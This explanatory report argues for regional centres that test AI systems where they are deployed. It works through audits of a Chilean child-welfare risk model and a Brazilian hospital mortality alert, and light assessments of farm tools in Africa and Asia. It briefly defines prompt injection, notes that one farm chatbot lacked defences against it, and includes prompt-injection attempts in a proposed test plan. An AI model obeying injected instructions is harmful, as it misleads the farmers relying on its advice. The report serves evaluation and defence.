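# Regional AI evaluation centres: what they would do before deployment and how they could be funded

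## What a regional AI evaluation centre is and why location matters

A regional AI evaluation centre is a body shared by several countries that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems under the conditions in which those countries will use them. Its staff would test each system in local languages, with data about the people it will judge or advise, and where possible inside the hospital, ministry or bank that plans to use it. The idea is still mostly a proposal, but commercial auditors, aid programmes, European test facilities and government institutes already do parts of the job, and older regional bodies do something comparable for medicines and cars. Whether a centre would be worth having depends on what it tests, who can demand a test, what follows from a bad result, and who pays.

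### Basic terms

Suppose a hospital buys software that translates doctors' instructions for patients. It did well when its developer tested it in English and a few other widely spoken languages. But many of the hospital's patients speak Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and nobody has tested the software in Tigrinya.

Although the hospital is invented, machine translation has produced the kind of errors it risks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts whom the General Assembly appointed, lists Tigrinya machine translations that turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* gives a milder example,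 in which "waters have broken", the usual phrase for the start of labour, became "thrown away water".

The model is the trained component that translates one language into another. The system consists of the model, its data, the screen on which a nurse reads the output, the nurse, and the rule on whether a second person checks the text before the patient goes home. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Its deployment context includes the language, the patients, the institution, the power supply and the law. Pre-deployment testing means testing a system before it affects people in a particular place, so a tool that London hospitals have used for years would still need testing before it is used in Asmara.

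An audit demands more than a test. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, reserve the word for a structured, independent examination of one specific system, in use or close to it, that ends in documented findings. If the hospital or the development bank that financed the purchase hires the auditor, the result is a second-party evaluation. A university laboratory with no stake in the tool would produce a third-party one. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the same audit of a Brazilian hospital system, commissioned by the Inter-American Development Bank, as second-party in their text and third-party in a table. Who commissions the work still matters, because that party often decides whether anyone else sees the findings.

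Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation confirms that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent to do its work. Even with both, the hospital may still not know whether the translations are right. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, covers an organisation's governance processes and paperwork but not the behaviour of deployed systems. A developer could therefore hold that certificate and still sell a tool that confuses antibiotics with insecticides.

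Reliance means that a national authority uses another body's assessment as a basis for its own decision. This matters for any body that serves several countries. For example, health regulators in Eritrea and Ethiopia could both act on a single Tigrinya test instead of each having to run its own.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Government AI safety institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa argues that this work measures what she calls model risks but overlooks deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model is capable of, such as deceiving people, helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Deployment risks appear once an institution uses a system among particular people.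 Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in an untested language.

From this she concludes that an unchanged model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country, because the conditions around it differ. Safety rules written in rich countries tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that notices failures. Without these, a fault that would have consequences elsewhere may go unnoticed, or the people it hurts may have nowhere to complain. The available data also differs, so a credit model that depends on payroll records has little to use where most people work informally.

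A success in India supports the same reasoning. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel attributes the sight saved to the screening together with an existing care network that ensured patients got follow-up treatment. In a district with no eye clinic, an equally accurate algorithm would diagnose the disease but do little to prevent blindness. Elsewhere, the panel explicitly states that evaluations should assess the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users.

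Orembo's translation example suggests a good objection to the case for regional centres. A model that mistranslates "antibiotics" as "insecticides" will do so in Asmara, Geneva or San Francisco. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and this more general weakness is also the same wherever the model is used. One competent team with Tigrinya speakers could find such faults from anywhere and tell the developer, who can correct them for every user. Repeating the tests in each region would waste money. The case for central testing is stronger still for dangerous capabilities, since that work needs rare specialists and sometimes access to a model's internal workings.

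The objection is right that a laboratory on any continent can run many tests once they exist, but people who know the place have to write them. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* gives the example of a health test translated from English into an Indian language, which may contain nothing on the questions Indian users have about tuberculosis. Dias (2026), in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a widely used question-answering bias test that covers nine categories, including race and religion, but omits caste. Before evaluators in India could use it to test models, they had to adapt it by reviewing the question templates by hand, having annotators check them for local relevance, machine-translating them into seven languages, having people verify the translations, and devising new metrics.

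Other faults appear only once the system is assembled. For example, a busy nurse may not catch a bad translation, or the tool may fail when the connection drops. Misuse also varies by place. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language. Safeguards designed around other habits may miss it. Local developers also adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and this can weaken the original safeguards. A central test of the original model then no longer covers the version people are using. If a ministry builds a risk score from its own records, there is no central version to test.

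The objection narrows a regional centre's job but does not eliminate it. A centre that spent its budget rerunning general safety tests on imported frontier models would mostly duplicate work. It would contribute more by writing local tests, sharing them with developers and other laboratories, and examining complete systems where people use them.

### How much independent testing exists

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or roughly ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They compare this with 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, a figure from Smart's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (2024).

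They left out journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and surveys of how ready a country is for AI. For Latin America, they list the Brazilian hospital audit, a university laboratory's audit of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in Salta, Argentina, and a court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. They add two audits by their own organisation, Eticas, that the commissioning institutions never released. For India, they found three academic audits, all of commercial face or speech recognition services and none of a government system. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. In Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, they found no fully published audit.

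The total is less certain than it looks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe no formal search procedure, so it reflects what their team knew of or could find. It also depends on how one counts batches of lighter assessments. A Chilean university group has done more than a dozen, and Eticas did thirteen with a German aid programme. Counted individually, those alone would exceed twenty, so the total holds only if each batch counts as one entry or is excluded. The 234 is also an awkward comparison, because it covers one region and there is little or no public information on whether most of those algorithms are still in use.

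Eticas also has an interest in the answer, because its commercial arm sells audits and the paper recommends that funders require independent evaluation as a condition of funding. That is a reason to check the number, but probably not to dismiss the gap. Even if the search missed two audits for every one it found, the total would still be under sixty across five regions over a decade.

The United Nations panel, which does not sell audits, reaches a compatible view. It calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, but poorer countries are further disadvantaged because little of the existing testing reaches them. Model development and evaluation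 cover a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, although the panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 already have the social and digital foundations for proper inclusion. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes uses unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin, as the panel more or less admits. Research on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. The Tigrinya errors show that dangerous mistranslation happens but not how often, so we can't use them to estimate how many patients a test would protect.

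### Why a region

Several countries might share a centre because few of them could staff one alone. Orembo doubts that all fifty-four African states could build their own sophisticated evaluation institutes, and would prefer one that works through the African Union. A centre would also need money, time and computing power. Dias, drawing on interviews with twenty practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, reports that paid access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars, that preparing and carrying out an evaluation can take several months or more, and that only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI.

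Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage is of funders and authorities that require assessments, rather than of experts. In their experience, small teams can assess systems cheaply with published methods, and expertise grows wherever someone pays for it. If they are right, pooling experts will not be enough, and a well-equipped centre could stand idle because no ministry has to send it systems to test. Their account is partly compatible with the case for pooling experts, since sharing staff makes each test cheaper and requiring tests creates demand for them.

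Language is a mixed argument for organising evaluation by region. Tigrinya is spoken on both sides of a border, so one test set could serve two countries. But Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* puts the number of African languages at over 2,000, and no single centre will cover them all. Some languages are also shared across continents. A Portuguese medical test might be as useful to Mozambique as to Brazil, so for some test materials it may be better to group countries by language than by location. Priorities differ too. Dias finds that fraud by criminal groups is a leading worry in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states care more about environmental damage and control over indigenous data. A regional centre would have to choose which languages and concerns to cover.

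A single global body could store tests and set common methods, but it would have to cover many more languages and would be further from the hospitals where AI is used. The United Nations panel suggests that national and regional safety institutes may help countries build capacity, though it does not compare the two. The Tech Global Institute made a more specific proposal, asking the Geneva dialogue for regional AI audit units and compulsory disclosure of failure rates by language and gender, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*.

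Bargaining power may be the best reason for countries to combine. A small country often hosts none of the computers that run an imported system, holds none of its documentation, and accounts for very little of the supplier's sales. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that when the documentation is in one jurisdiction, the training process in a second and the affected people in a third, each party can truthfully say that the obligation belongs to someone else. Orembo notes that even the government safety institutes that test frontier models depend on voluntary arrangements with the developers. A group of countries that agreed to buy nothing without a test would be harder to ignore than one health ministry. But the leverage would come from that agreement, and a centre whose members kept buying untested systems would have no better claim to a supplier's records than Amnesty had in Telangana.

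## Two audits in Latin America: what testing in context finds

Eticas, which produced the count of published audits above, has audited two Latin American systems. One scores children for a government ministry, and the other warns hospital staff about patients who may die. Both systems were already in use, so neither audit was a pre-deployment test. But many of the faults Eticas found existed before launch, so the audits are a fair guide to what an earlier test could have caught.

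### A child-welfare model and its proxy target

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a model that estimates which children are at risk of having their rights violated, for example through abuse or neglect. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard first reported the findings in 2026, without naming the country.

The country is almost certainly Chile. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021), a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes a Chilean system with the same 280 variables, 3.9 million children and prediction target. Chilean officials also told Valderrama about hiring Eticas to audit it, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

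The 280 variables describe the child, the family and the neighbourhood, and come from sources such as school, criminal and child protection agency records. Every month the model ranks children by risk, and local childhood offices in pilot municipalities receive alerts about those in the top 5 percent. A case manager then tries up to three times to reach the family, which may never have asked for help. If the family agrees, the manager visits, assesses its needs and draws up a plan. Staff do not have to follow the ranking.

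Training a model like this requires past cases with known outcomes. The developers, from Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile and Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, needed a proxy target, a recorded event that stands in for the harm, because no database records whether a child's rights were violated. They tried five, all forms of contact with the child protection agency within two years, and chose separation from the family because the model predicted it best.

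That is a poor reason to choose a measure of harm. Many children suffer serious violations but never enter a separation programme, because the agency lacks capacity, a judge decides otherwise or the case is never referred. The model therefore flags children who resemble the agency's past caseload and is likely to miss those the state has never noticed. According to Valderrama, the developers' separation category also included teenagers in juvenile detention.

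The developers had no perfect alternative. They considered deaths, but these are rare and hard to predict, and it would have been awkward to tell a family that its score came from a model of child deaths. They did use deaths as a check, and found that among children who died of any cause within two years, their model for all ages had placed between 4.8 and 25.2 percent in its top 5 percent, depending on the age group. Random selection would have caught 5 percent. The check is rough because many children die of illnesses that no welfare record could predict, but for children aged 4 and 5 the model did no better than chance.

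### An AUC of 0.94 and a detection rate of 73 percent

The developers' headline result was an AUC of 0.94. If one child is picked at random from those the authorities later separated from their families, and another from those they did not, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the first child the higher score. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it is also the area under a graph of the share of true cases caught against the share of other children wrongly flagged, as the alert threshold changes.

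An AUC of 0.94 means that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model ranks the first as higher risk 94 percent of the time. But most of these comparisons are easy because most children show few signs of trouble, and a childhood office works from a list with a cut-off. Eticas found that, at the threshold in use, the model detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated and missed about one in four. A caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" might wrongly set aside a child it did not flag. Eticas recommended giving caseworkers the detection rate instead.

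They would also need to know how many of the flagged children are true cases, which depends heavily on how rare separation is. It happens to roughly 3 children in every 1,000. The table below illustrates this by applying the audit's figures to all 3.9 million children, assuming that Eticas measured the 73 percent at the 5 percent alert threshold.

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
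| Flagged | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| All children | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

On these numbers, about 4.4 percent of flagged children, or one in 23, are true cases. Even a perfect model would reach only 6 percent, because the threshold flags 195,000 children and there are only 11,700 cases to find. The 4.4 percent rate is about fifteen times the rate among children in general. Whether that is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. A one-in-23 chance would not come close to justifying the removal of a child, but it may justify offering a family help that it can refuse.

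The assumption about the threshold is probably right. The developers' own results, which Valderrama obtained through a freedom of information request, show detection rates of 68.5 to 77.5 percent at the top 5 percent, depending on age.

But these rates cover all children, including those the agency already knew. The childhood offices do preventive work and set aside cases already in the agency's network. When the developers removed the agency's records from the model, detection fell to between 40 and 63 percent. So the model may perform worse for the children the offices can help.

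### Which children the model flags

Eticas compared how often the model predicted high risk in different groups. The ratio for high-risk predictions rose with age, from 0.77 for children up to 3 to 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The ratio was 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for others, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Other variables presumably carried much of the same information. Leaving out indigenous status mainly made the disparity harder to monitor.

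Ratios like these do not prove that a model is wrong, since teenagers may really face separation more often than toddlers. An auditor can check by comparing predictions with actual separations in each group, but separation is only a proxy for danger. The citizenship gap is more worrying than the age gap because many migrant children have no national identification number and so barely appear in the records. If the agency rarely reaches them, a model that gives them low scores could predict separation quite accurately while missing children in danger.

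Family history had a larger effect. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times more likely to get a high-risk prediction. Scores also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector.

The developers had similarly found that their model was better at identifying cases in poorer households, which use more public services and leave more records. They thought this was tolerable because a high score leads only to an offer of voluntary help. Valderrama is less comfortable with it because a family that never asked for help may find the contact invasive, and the consent form did not explain that an algorithm had produced a risk score.

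The model scored some children even though its training data included no one like them. The developers needed two years of records after the prediction date, and the agency takes on only children under 18, so they left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data. They still recommended using the model for this age group, assuming that their risk factors resemble those of 14- and 15-year-olds. This may be true, but they had not tested it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report the same problem for children whose records had no information about their parents.

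### Robot Laura

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that monitors hospital records for signs that a patient is getting worse. By 2021 it had analysed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which published the full report, *Robô Laura* (2021). The IDB says the company behind the system took part voluntarily. The audit is better labelled "second-party" because in July 2020 the bank had also approved a $160,000 project to use another Laura product for screening emergency patients, described in IDB's *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

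The model uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, along with the patient's age, sex, room, ward and length of stay, to estimate the risk of death in hospital. Hospitals with five years of suitable records get their own version, while others get a general model trained on 121,000 admissions to six hospitals. In both cases, after a test period, local doctors choose the score that counts as high risk.

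The company gave Eticas 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. The system had predicted death for 31.2 percent of the men and 26.2 percent of the women, but only 17.4 percent of the men and 12.3 percent of the women died. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this over-prediction as deliberate. The cut-off for an alert was 0.069, an estimated risk of death of about 7 percent. A low cut-off produces many false alarms but few missed deaths, and the system missed 12 of the 235 men who died and 11 of the 186 women.

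The most striking difference was among patients aged 18 to 39. Precision, the share of flagged patients who died, was 67.9 percent for men and 39.3 percent for women. Eticas concluded that the system underestimates the risk to younger women and recommended that hospitals warn staff about it. The counts in the published report make this conclusion look doubtful.

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
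|---|---|---|
| All patients | 143 | 217 |
| Died | 20 | 12 |
| Flagged as high risk | 28 | 28 |
| Flagged and died | 19 | 11 |
| Flagged and survived | 9 | 17 |
| Died without being flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 67.9 percent | 39.3 percent |
| Share of survivors flagged | 7.3 percent | 8.3 percent |

Low precision means a larger share of alarms are false, which is the opposite of underestimating risk. Among patients who survived, false alarms were about equally common for men and women. Precision was lower for women mostly because fewer of them died, the same base-rate effect as in the child-welfare model. If young women had died as often as young men, the system's precision for women would have been about 64 percent at the same error rates. The IDB report lists the high share of young women who went home alive as one possible explanation for the lower precision.

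If the system underestimated women's risk, we would expect it to miss a larger share of deaths among women than among men. Among the younger patients, it missed 8.3 percent of women's deaths and 5 percent of men's, but each figure represents a single death. Among patients aged 40 to 59, it missed four of 52 deaths among women and two of 60 among men, while over 60 it missed a slightly larger share of men's deaths. There may be a real difference, but this hospital has too few records to establish it.

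The false alarms may also include correct warnings. Staff at this hospital were already using Laura, so some flagged patients may have survived because a nurse responded to the alert. These cases appear in the data as wrong predictions.

### What a test before launch could have found

Several of the faults were visible in documents. Anyone who read the child-welfare developers' report could have learned that the model used separation as a proxy for rights violations, that its training data left out 16- and 17-year-olds, and that its detection rate was much less impressive than its AUC. The variable list had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Documents and interviews were enough to show that Laura used a patient's bed number as a pseudonym, which makes the patient easier to identify.

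The Chilean ministry could have asked for such a review when it bought the model, but it set no minimum ethical standards for judging bids and left the sole bidder to identify the ethical issues itself. *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, from the Auckland researchers' centre, CSDA, describes the centre's contribution as a feasibility study under a contract originally for three months.

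Finding other faults required retrospective data (records of people whose outcomes are already known). These faults included the disparities by nationality and indigenous status, and the heavy weight the child-welfare model gave to very rare entries, such as substance abuse by the mother, which appeared in 0.3 percent of cases. The developers' data ended in June 2018, before the pilot offices opened in 2019, so an auditor could have done this analysis before any family got a call.

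Laura's company already gave each hospital's managers the system's overall error rates after the first modelling. Breaking them down by sex and age would have taken little extra work, but a single hospital has too few deaths among younger patients to give a meaningful result for them. A regional centre could help by combining records from many hospitals, though this would take time because the hospitals keep records in different formats and choose different cut-offs.

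A silent trial run, in which a system processes live data but nobody acts on its output, would have tested for different problems. The child-welfare developers warned that officials might have changed some of the historical records after the date from which the model was supposed to predict. The model could then have learned from information that would not exist at the time of a real prediction. The developers said the way to identify the affected variables was to run the model on live data.

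For Laura, a silent trial would have made it possible to tell false alarms from saved lives, because staff would not have seen the alerts. It would also have given results fairly soon, since patients usually die or go home within days or weeks. A full silent trial of the child-welfare model would have meant waiting two years.

A hospital or ministry could not have learned from any of this whether the system helps anyone. That requires measuring outcomes, preferably with a comparison group. *Sepsis risk assessment* (Kalil, Dias, Rocha and colleagues, 2018) compared 60 patients from the six months before and after a private hospital in Curitiba installed an earlier version of Laura. The time from the first sign of infection to an antibiotic prescription did not change significantly. Average time to care fell from 305 to 280 minutes, which is encouraging, but other changes at the hospital could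 explain the drop, and faster care may not have improved survival.

Chile's government arranged for the United Nations Development Programme to evaluate the childhood offices, with a focus on family therapy. The evaluation could show that the offices help families without showing that the risk score helps the offices choose which families to help.

Once a system is in use, it also changes the data. If an office helps a family stay together, a correct alert will later look like a false one. If more families come into contact with the agency, the scores of children related to them may rise, whether or not those children are in danger. Only monitoring over several years would detect these effects.

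### One report published, one withheld

The Laura report is freely available in Portuguese and Spanish, and fAIr LAC (2022), the development bank's regional initiative on responsible AI, lists it among the resources in its toolkit. Outsiders can use its tables to check the auditors' work, as with the figures for younger women above. They can also catch smaller errors. In the text, the system's predicted death rate is double the actual rate for men and triple for women, but in the table it is 1.8 and 2.1 times the actual rate. Publication does not guarantee that anything improves. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the findings informed the company and a regional policy programme, but they do not say whether the company recalibrated the model.

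Eticas delivered the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The Chilean pilot offices had already taken on 1,529 families by the end of January 2020. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the unpublished audit "informed no one", which is probably an overstatement, because the commissioning institutions had the recommendations and could have acted on them privately. Nobody outside those institutions can check whether they did, and Eticas does not know whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations. It assumes the system is still running.

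Some of the withheld report's findings became public anyway. A year after Eticas delivered it, Valderrama published the choice of proxy, the missing age group, the detection rates and the bias towards poorer families, all from the developers' own report. The findings that were not public until 2026 were mostly those that required access to the children's data, including the gaps by nationality and indigenous status. Public information on such systems is still patchy in Chile. The country's transparency watchdog, the Consejo para la Transparencia, reviewed automated systems that influence access to state benefits and services for its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). It warned of gaps in what the public can find out, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

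Secrecy may have helped Eticas get more data. Under a confidentiality agreement, it got broad access to data on 3.9 million children, whereas for the public audit it worked with 2,874 records that the company supplied. A ministry that expects bad publicity might refuse to open its files. Two cases are too few to tell how often that would happen, but a regional centre would need to agree on publication before it saw any data, perhaps through the funder's contracts for the system.

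Such an agreement could keep individual records confidential and still release results for groups. The Chilean ministry refused to give Valderrama even a breakdown by sex, age, disability and migrant status of the children its system had identified as at risk, saying the figures might identify them. That concern is reasonable in a small municipality with a handful of cases, but national percentages are unlikely to identify anyone.

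## Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia: how a test can be run on a small budget

Few AI projects in poorer countries are likely to get an audit as thorough as the two in Latin America. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ, the German government's development agency, carried out thirteen much lighter reviews. These Responsible AI Assessments covered projects in Africa and Asia that GIZ's FAIR Forward programme was supporting. A small assessment took about half a working week and produced a short report of risks and possible fixes.

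Most of the projects that Galdon Clavell and Magaard list were tools for farming, climate and public services. They include software that identifies disease in photos of cashew crops in Ghana, a landslide warning system in Rwanda, crop maps in Telangana, and a Ugandan tool that detects buildings in images to work out where off-grid electricity is needed. Five were chatbots or similar question-answering services, and one was a collection of material in Kenyan languages for training other systems. Most were at an early stage when Eticas assessed them, so these assessments were closer to pre-deployment testing than the Latin American audits were.

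The assessors looked for five kinds of risk: bias and fairness, privacy and confidentiality, reliability, governance (including who is responsible when something goes wrong), and security and misuse. *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure, and GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication* (2026) gives the time each step takes.

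The project team first spends half an hour on a survey and also fills in a model card, a short description of the system's data, purpose and known limits. The assessors use these to form hypotheses about what might go wrong, then narrow the list in a scoping call of up to an hour. They spend six or seven hours on the documents before a "deep dive", a discussion of up to two hours with the developers, outside experts and, ideally, people who will use the system. Writing up takes another four to six hours. GIZ puts the total at 18 to 20 hours, although the steps it lists add up to between 14 and 18.5. Neither figure seems to include the time of everyone on the calls.

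The report is three to five pages long. Martín Zamorano and colleagues suggest that each recommendation include an action, a person responsible and a deadline. They also advise holding at least one follow-up call to check progress and repeating the whole assessment as the system develops.

### Coffee yields in Uganda

The coffee project uses photographs that smallholders take of their plants to estimate how much a farm will produce. Farmers can share the estimates with cooperatives and other organisations, which give them growing advice. The assessors also asked about loans, because a low estimate might make it harder for a farmer to borrow.

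They suspected four sources of bias. The training photos came mainly from regions with more advanced farming practices, so the model might misjudge farms elsewhere. Farmers without smartphones might be missing from the data. The people who labelled the photos might have had fixed ideas of what a healthy plant looks like, such as how well pruned it should be. Historical records might understate women's role in coffee farming.

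For the deep dive, the assessors rewrote the guide's general questions to fit coffee. For example, "Is the data representative?" became a question about whether the data covered different regions, altitudes and farming practices. They recommended balancing the data between men and women, letting farmers describe their own practices in the app, and anonymising records before publishing them. These changes cost little while a system is new, but they can conflict. The suggested app feature would collect location and farm size, which the assessors warned could identify a farmer.

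The published account gives no error rates for the coffee model, so it shows where the model might be unfair but not whether it is. To find out, someone would have to compare the estimates with the weight of coffee harvested on a sample of farms, and break down the errors by region and by the farmer's sex. If whole types of farm are missing from the photos, giving more weight to existing photos, as the assessors suggested for gender imbalance, will not fix the problem.

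### Farm advice in Kenya and Bihar

Another assessment covered a platform that advises smallholders and agricultural extension officers in Kenya and in Bihar, a state in eastern India. The platform uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results.

The developers had already done a lot of work on accuracy. They checked answers against curated questions, measured how well the search worked, and had people review sensitive topics. But they had no procedure for AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into a message or document to make the model ignore its original ones. Because several organisations supplied the data, models and services, it was also unclear who would correct bad advice once it had reached a farmer.

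Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the platform. It was probably part of a project within FAIR Forward, funded by the Gates Foundation, that built five farm advice services in the same two places. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical question through one of them. A farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. One model turns the speech into text and another translates it into English. The system looks up the weather forecast and planting guides, a language model writes an answer, and two more steps turn it into spoken Swahili. She hears it five to eight seconds later.

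An error at any step can make the answer wrong. In Hindi, the speech system sometimes transcribed "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, so the farmer got an answer about the wrong thing. Translation software confused some spellings of the word for paddy rice with the word for money. In Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, the developers trained a very good speech recognition model on 76 hours of checked recordings, but results were much worse when they combined it with translation, a problem that testing the speech model alone would not have revealed. One possible reason is that the translations varied with how the accents were written.

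Collis and colleagues also built a set of 114 questions with model answers, drawing partly on almost 29,000 questions from users. Agronomists graded several language models' answers for factual correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, and for whether a farmer could act on them. All the models scored highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is an encouraging sign of the models' knowledge of farming, but the questions were in English, and the test did not cover the speech and translation steps where the Hindi and Gikuyu errors arose.

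### What a light assessment leaves undone

Eticas found material risks in every project, in far less time than a full audit would take. But the assessments had no pass mark, and when every system has faults, a ministry needs to know which faults are bad enough to delay a launch. Martín Zamorano and colleagues say the method is not an audit and cannot guarantee that a system is harmless. In 2024 they also said its use on generative AI still needed evaluating, which matters for the chatbots.

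The assessors could see documents, code and data only because project teams were willing to share them and the teams' funder had arranged it. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, a team that fixed every fault got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding. There was apparently no penalty for ignoring the report. GIZ's *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) gives the programme's dates as 2019 to 2026, so the organisation that persuaded teams to take part may not be around to check on them.

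Some of the assessments began before anything was built, while GIZ offered others only after it had helped build the system. GIZ's *Lessons Learned* (2026) describes starting early as much more effective, because design choices become hard to reverse. For example, a tool designed around large farms may be difficult to adapt for smallholders later. This is the staff's judgement, not a measured comparison, but it is plausible. GIZ now advises making such assessments compulsory for large projects and writing early ethics checks into grants and contracts.

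### Using cheap checks first

A stricter test needs many answers read by experts, who have little time. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) suggests tiered testing, in which small, cheap AI models handle most of the material and pass only the hard cases to expensive ones. The paper covers frontier models and severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or a loss equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. The same approach could work for a chatbot, but the paper does not specify what makes a case hard or who does the work.

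| Tier | What it checks | What goes to the next tier | Staff and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Every answer, for the wrong language, the wrong crop, a banned product or a missing dose | Anything flagged, and all advice on pesticides | One engineer and a good desktop computer |
| Large model | Whether those answers agree with the approved documents | Contradictions and unclear cases | The same engineer, with paid access to a model |
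| Human experts | Unclear cases, plus a random sample of all answers | Serious errors, which go back to the developer | Two agronomists per language |

The random sample is essential because a small model may be no better at Gikuyu than the chatbot it is checking. Larger models may also be unreliable judges. When Collis and colleagues had a language model grade the farming answers, its average scores were close to the agronomists', but its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with theirs. Automated grading can find faults cheaply, but it shouldn't decide whether a system passes.

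Much of the software is free. Ireri and colleagues recommend Inspect, an open tool from the UK AI Security Institute that lets evaluators build a test and rerun it under different conditions. Inspect does not supply questions in African languages or reproduce a poor phone connection. Ireri and colleagues also suggest running compressed versions of open models on cheaper computers, applying for research credits, and sharing computing clusters between institutions.

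### A complete test of an advice chatbot

If a ministry of agriculture wanted to launch a phone service that advises farmers on pests, a regional centre could combine the GIZ method with a proper test of the service's answers. The centre could follow the same steps for a health chatbot, with nurses and doctors instead of agronomists.

At intake, the ministry would state which version it plans to launch, in which languages and for whom. GIZ's survey and model card would be enough to collect this information. The ministry would also name someone with the authority to delay the launch and agree on what the centre may publish.

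Next, the centre would work with farmers, extension officers and pesticide sellers to map the chatbot's users and the harms it could cause. The map should include people who never use the chatbot, such as a labourer who sprays whatever the farm owner was told to buy. Likely harms include a wrong dose, a banned product and a treatment meant for another crop. The centre would also use the map to decide which groups to test separately, for example men and women using basic phones or smartphones.

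The centre would then need access to the version farmers will use, including the phone line, as well as the list of source documents and permission to attempt prompt injection. It would not need the model's internal parameters. If it needs government records, it should get them before starting, because GIZ found that access to them often took far longer than expected and sometimes never came.

Native speakers would write the test questions, preferably based on questions farmers have asked, which can be incomplete or confusing. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali farm advice system, gives the example "Which pesticide should I spray?", which doesn't name the crop. Farmers may also type Bengali in Latin letters, or send a photo of a rice leaf while asking about potatoes. The answer key has to allow for cases where the right response is to ask for more information or refer the farmer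 to a person. For a phone service, the questions should be recordings in a range of accents, some with background noise.

The centre needs two sets of questions. The first is a random selection of ordinary questions, which shows how often the chatbot fails in normal use. The second is a set of deliberately difficult questions, such as those about poisoning or pesticide doses, which shows how it behaves when a mistake would be most dangerous. Mixing the two would give an error rate that doesn't describe either situation.

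Before anyone sees the answers, the centre and the ministry should write down what counts as a pass. They might define a serious error as advice that could poison someone, destroy a crop or delay urgent medical care, and set a maximum rate for such errors. If they set the limit afterwards, they will be under pressure to choose one the product has already met.

Two experts who speak the language would grade each answer separately, and a third would settle disagreements. They could use the five measures from Kenya and Bihar, but they would need to score serious errors separately, because an answer can be clear, relevant and complete and still have a decimal point in the wrong place.

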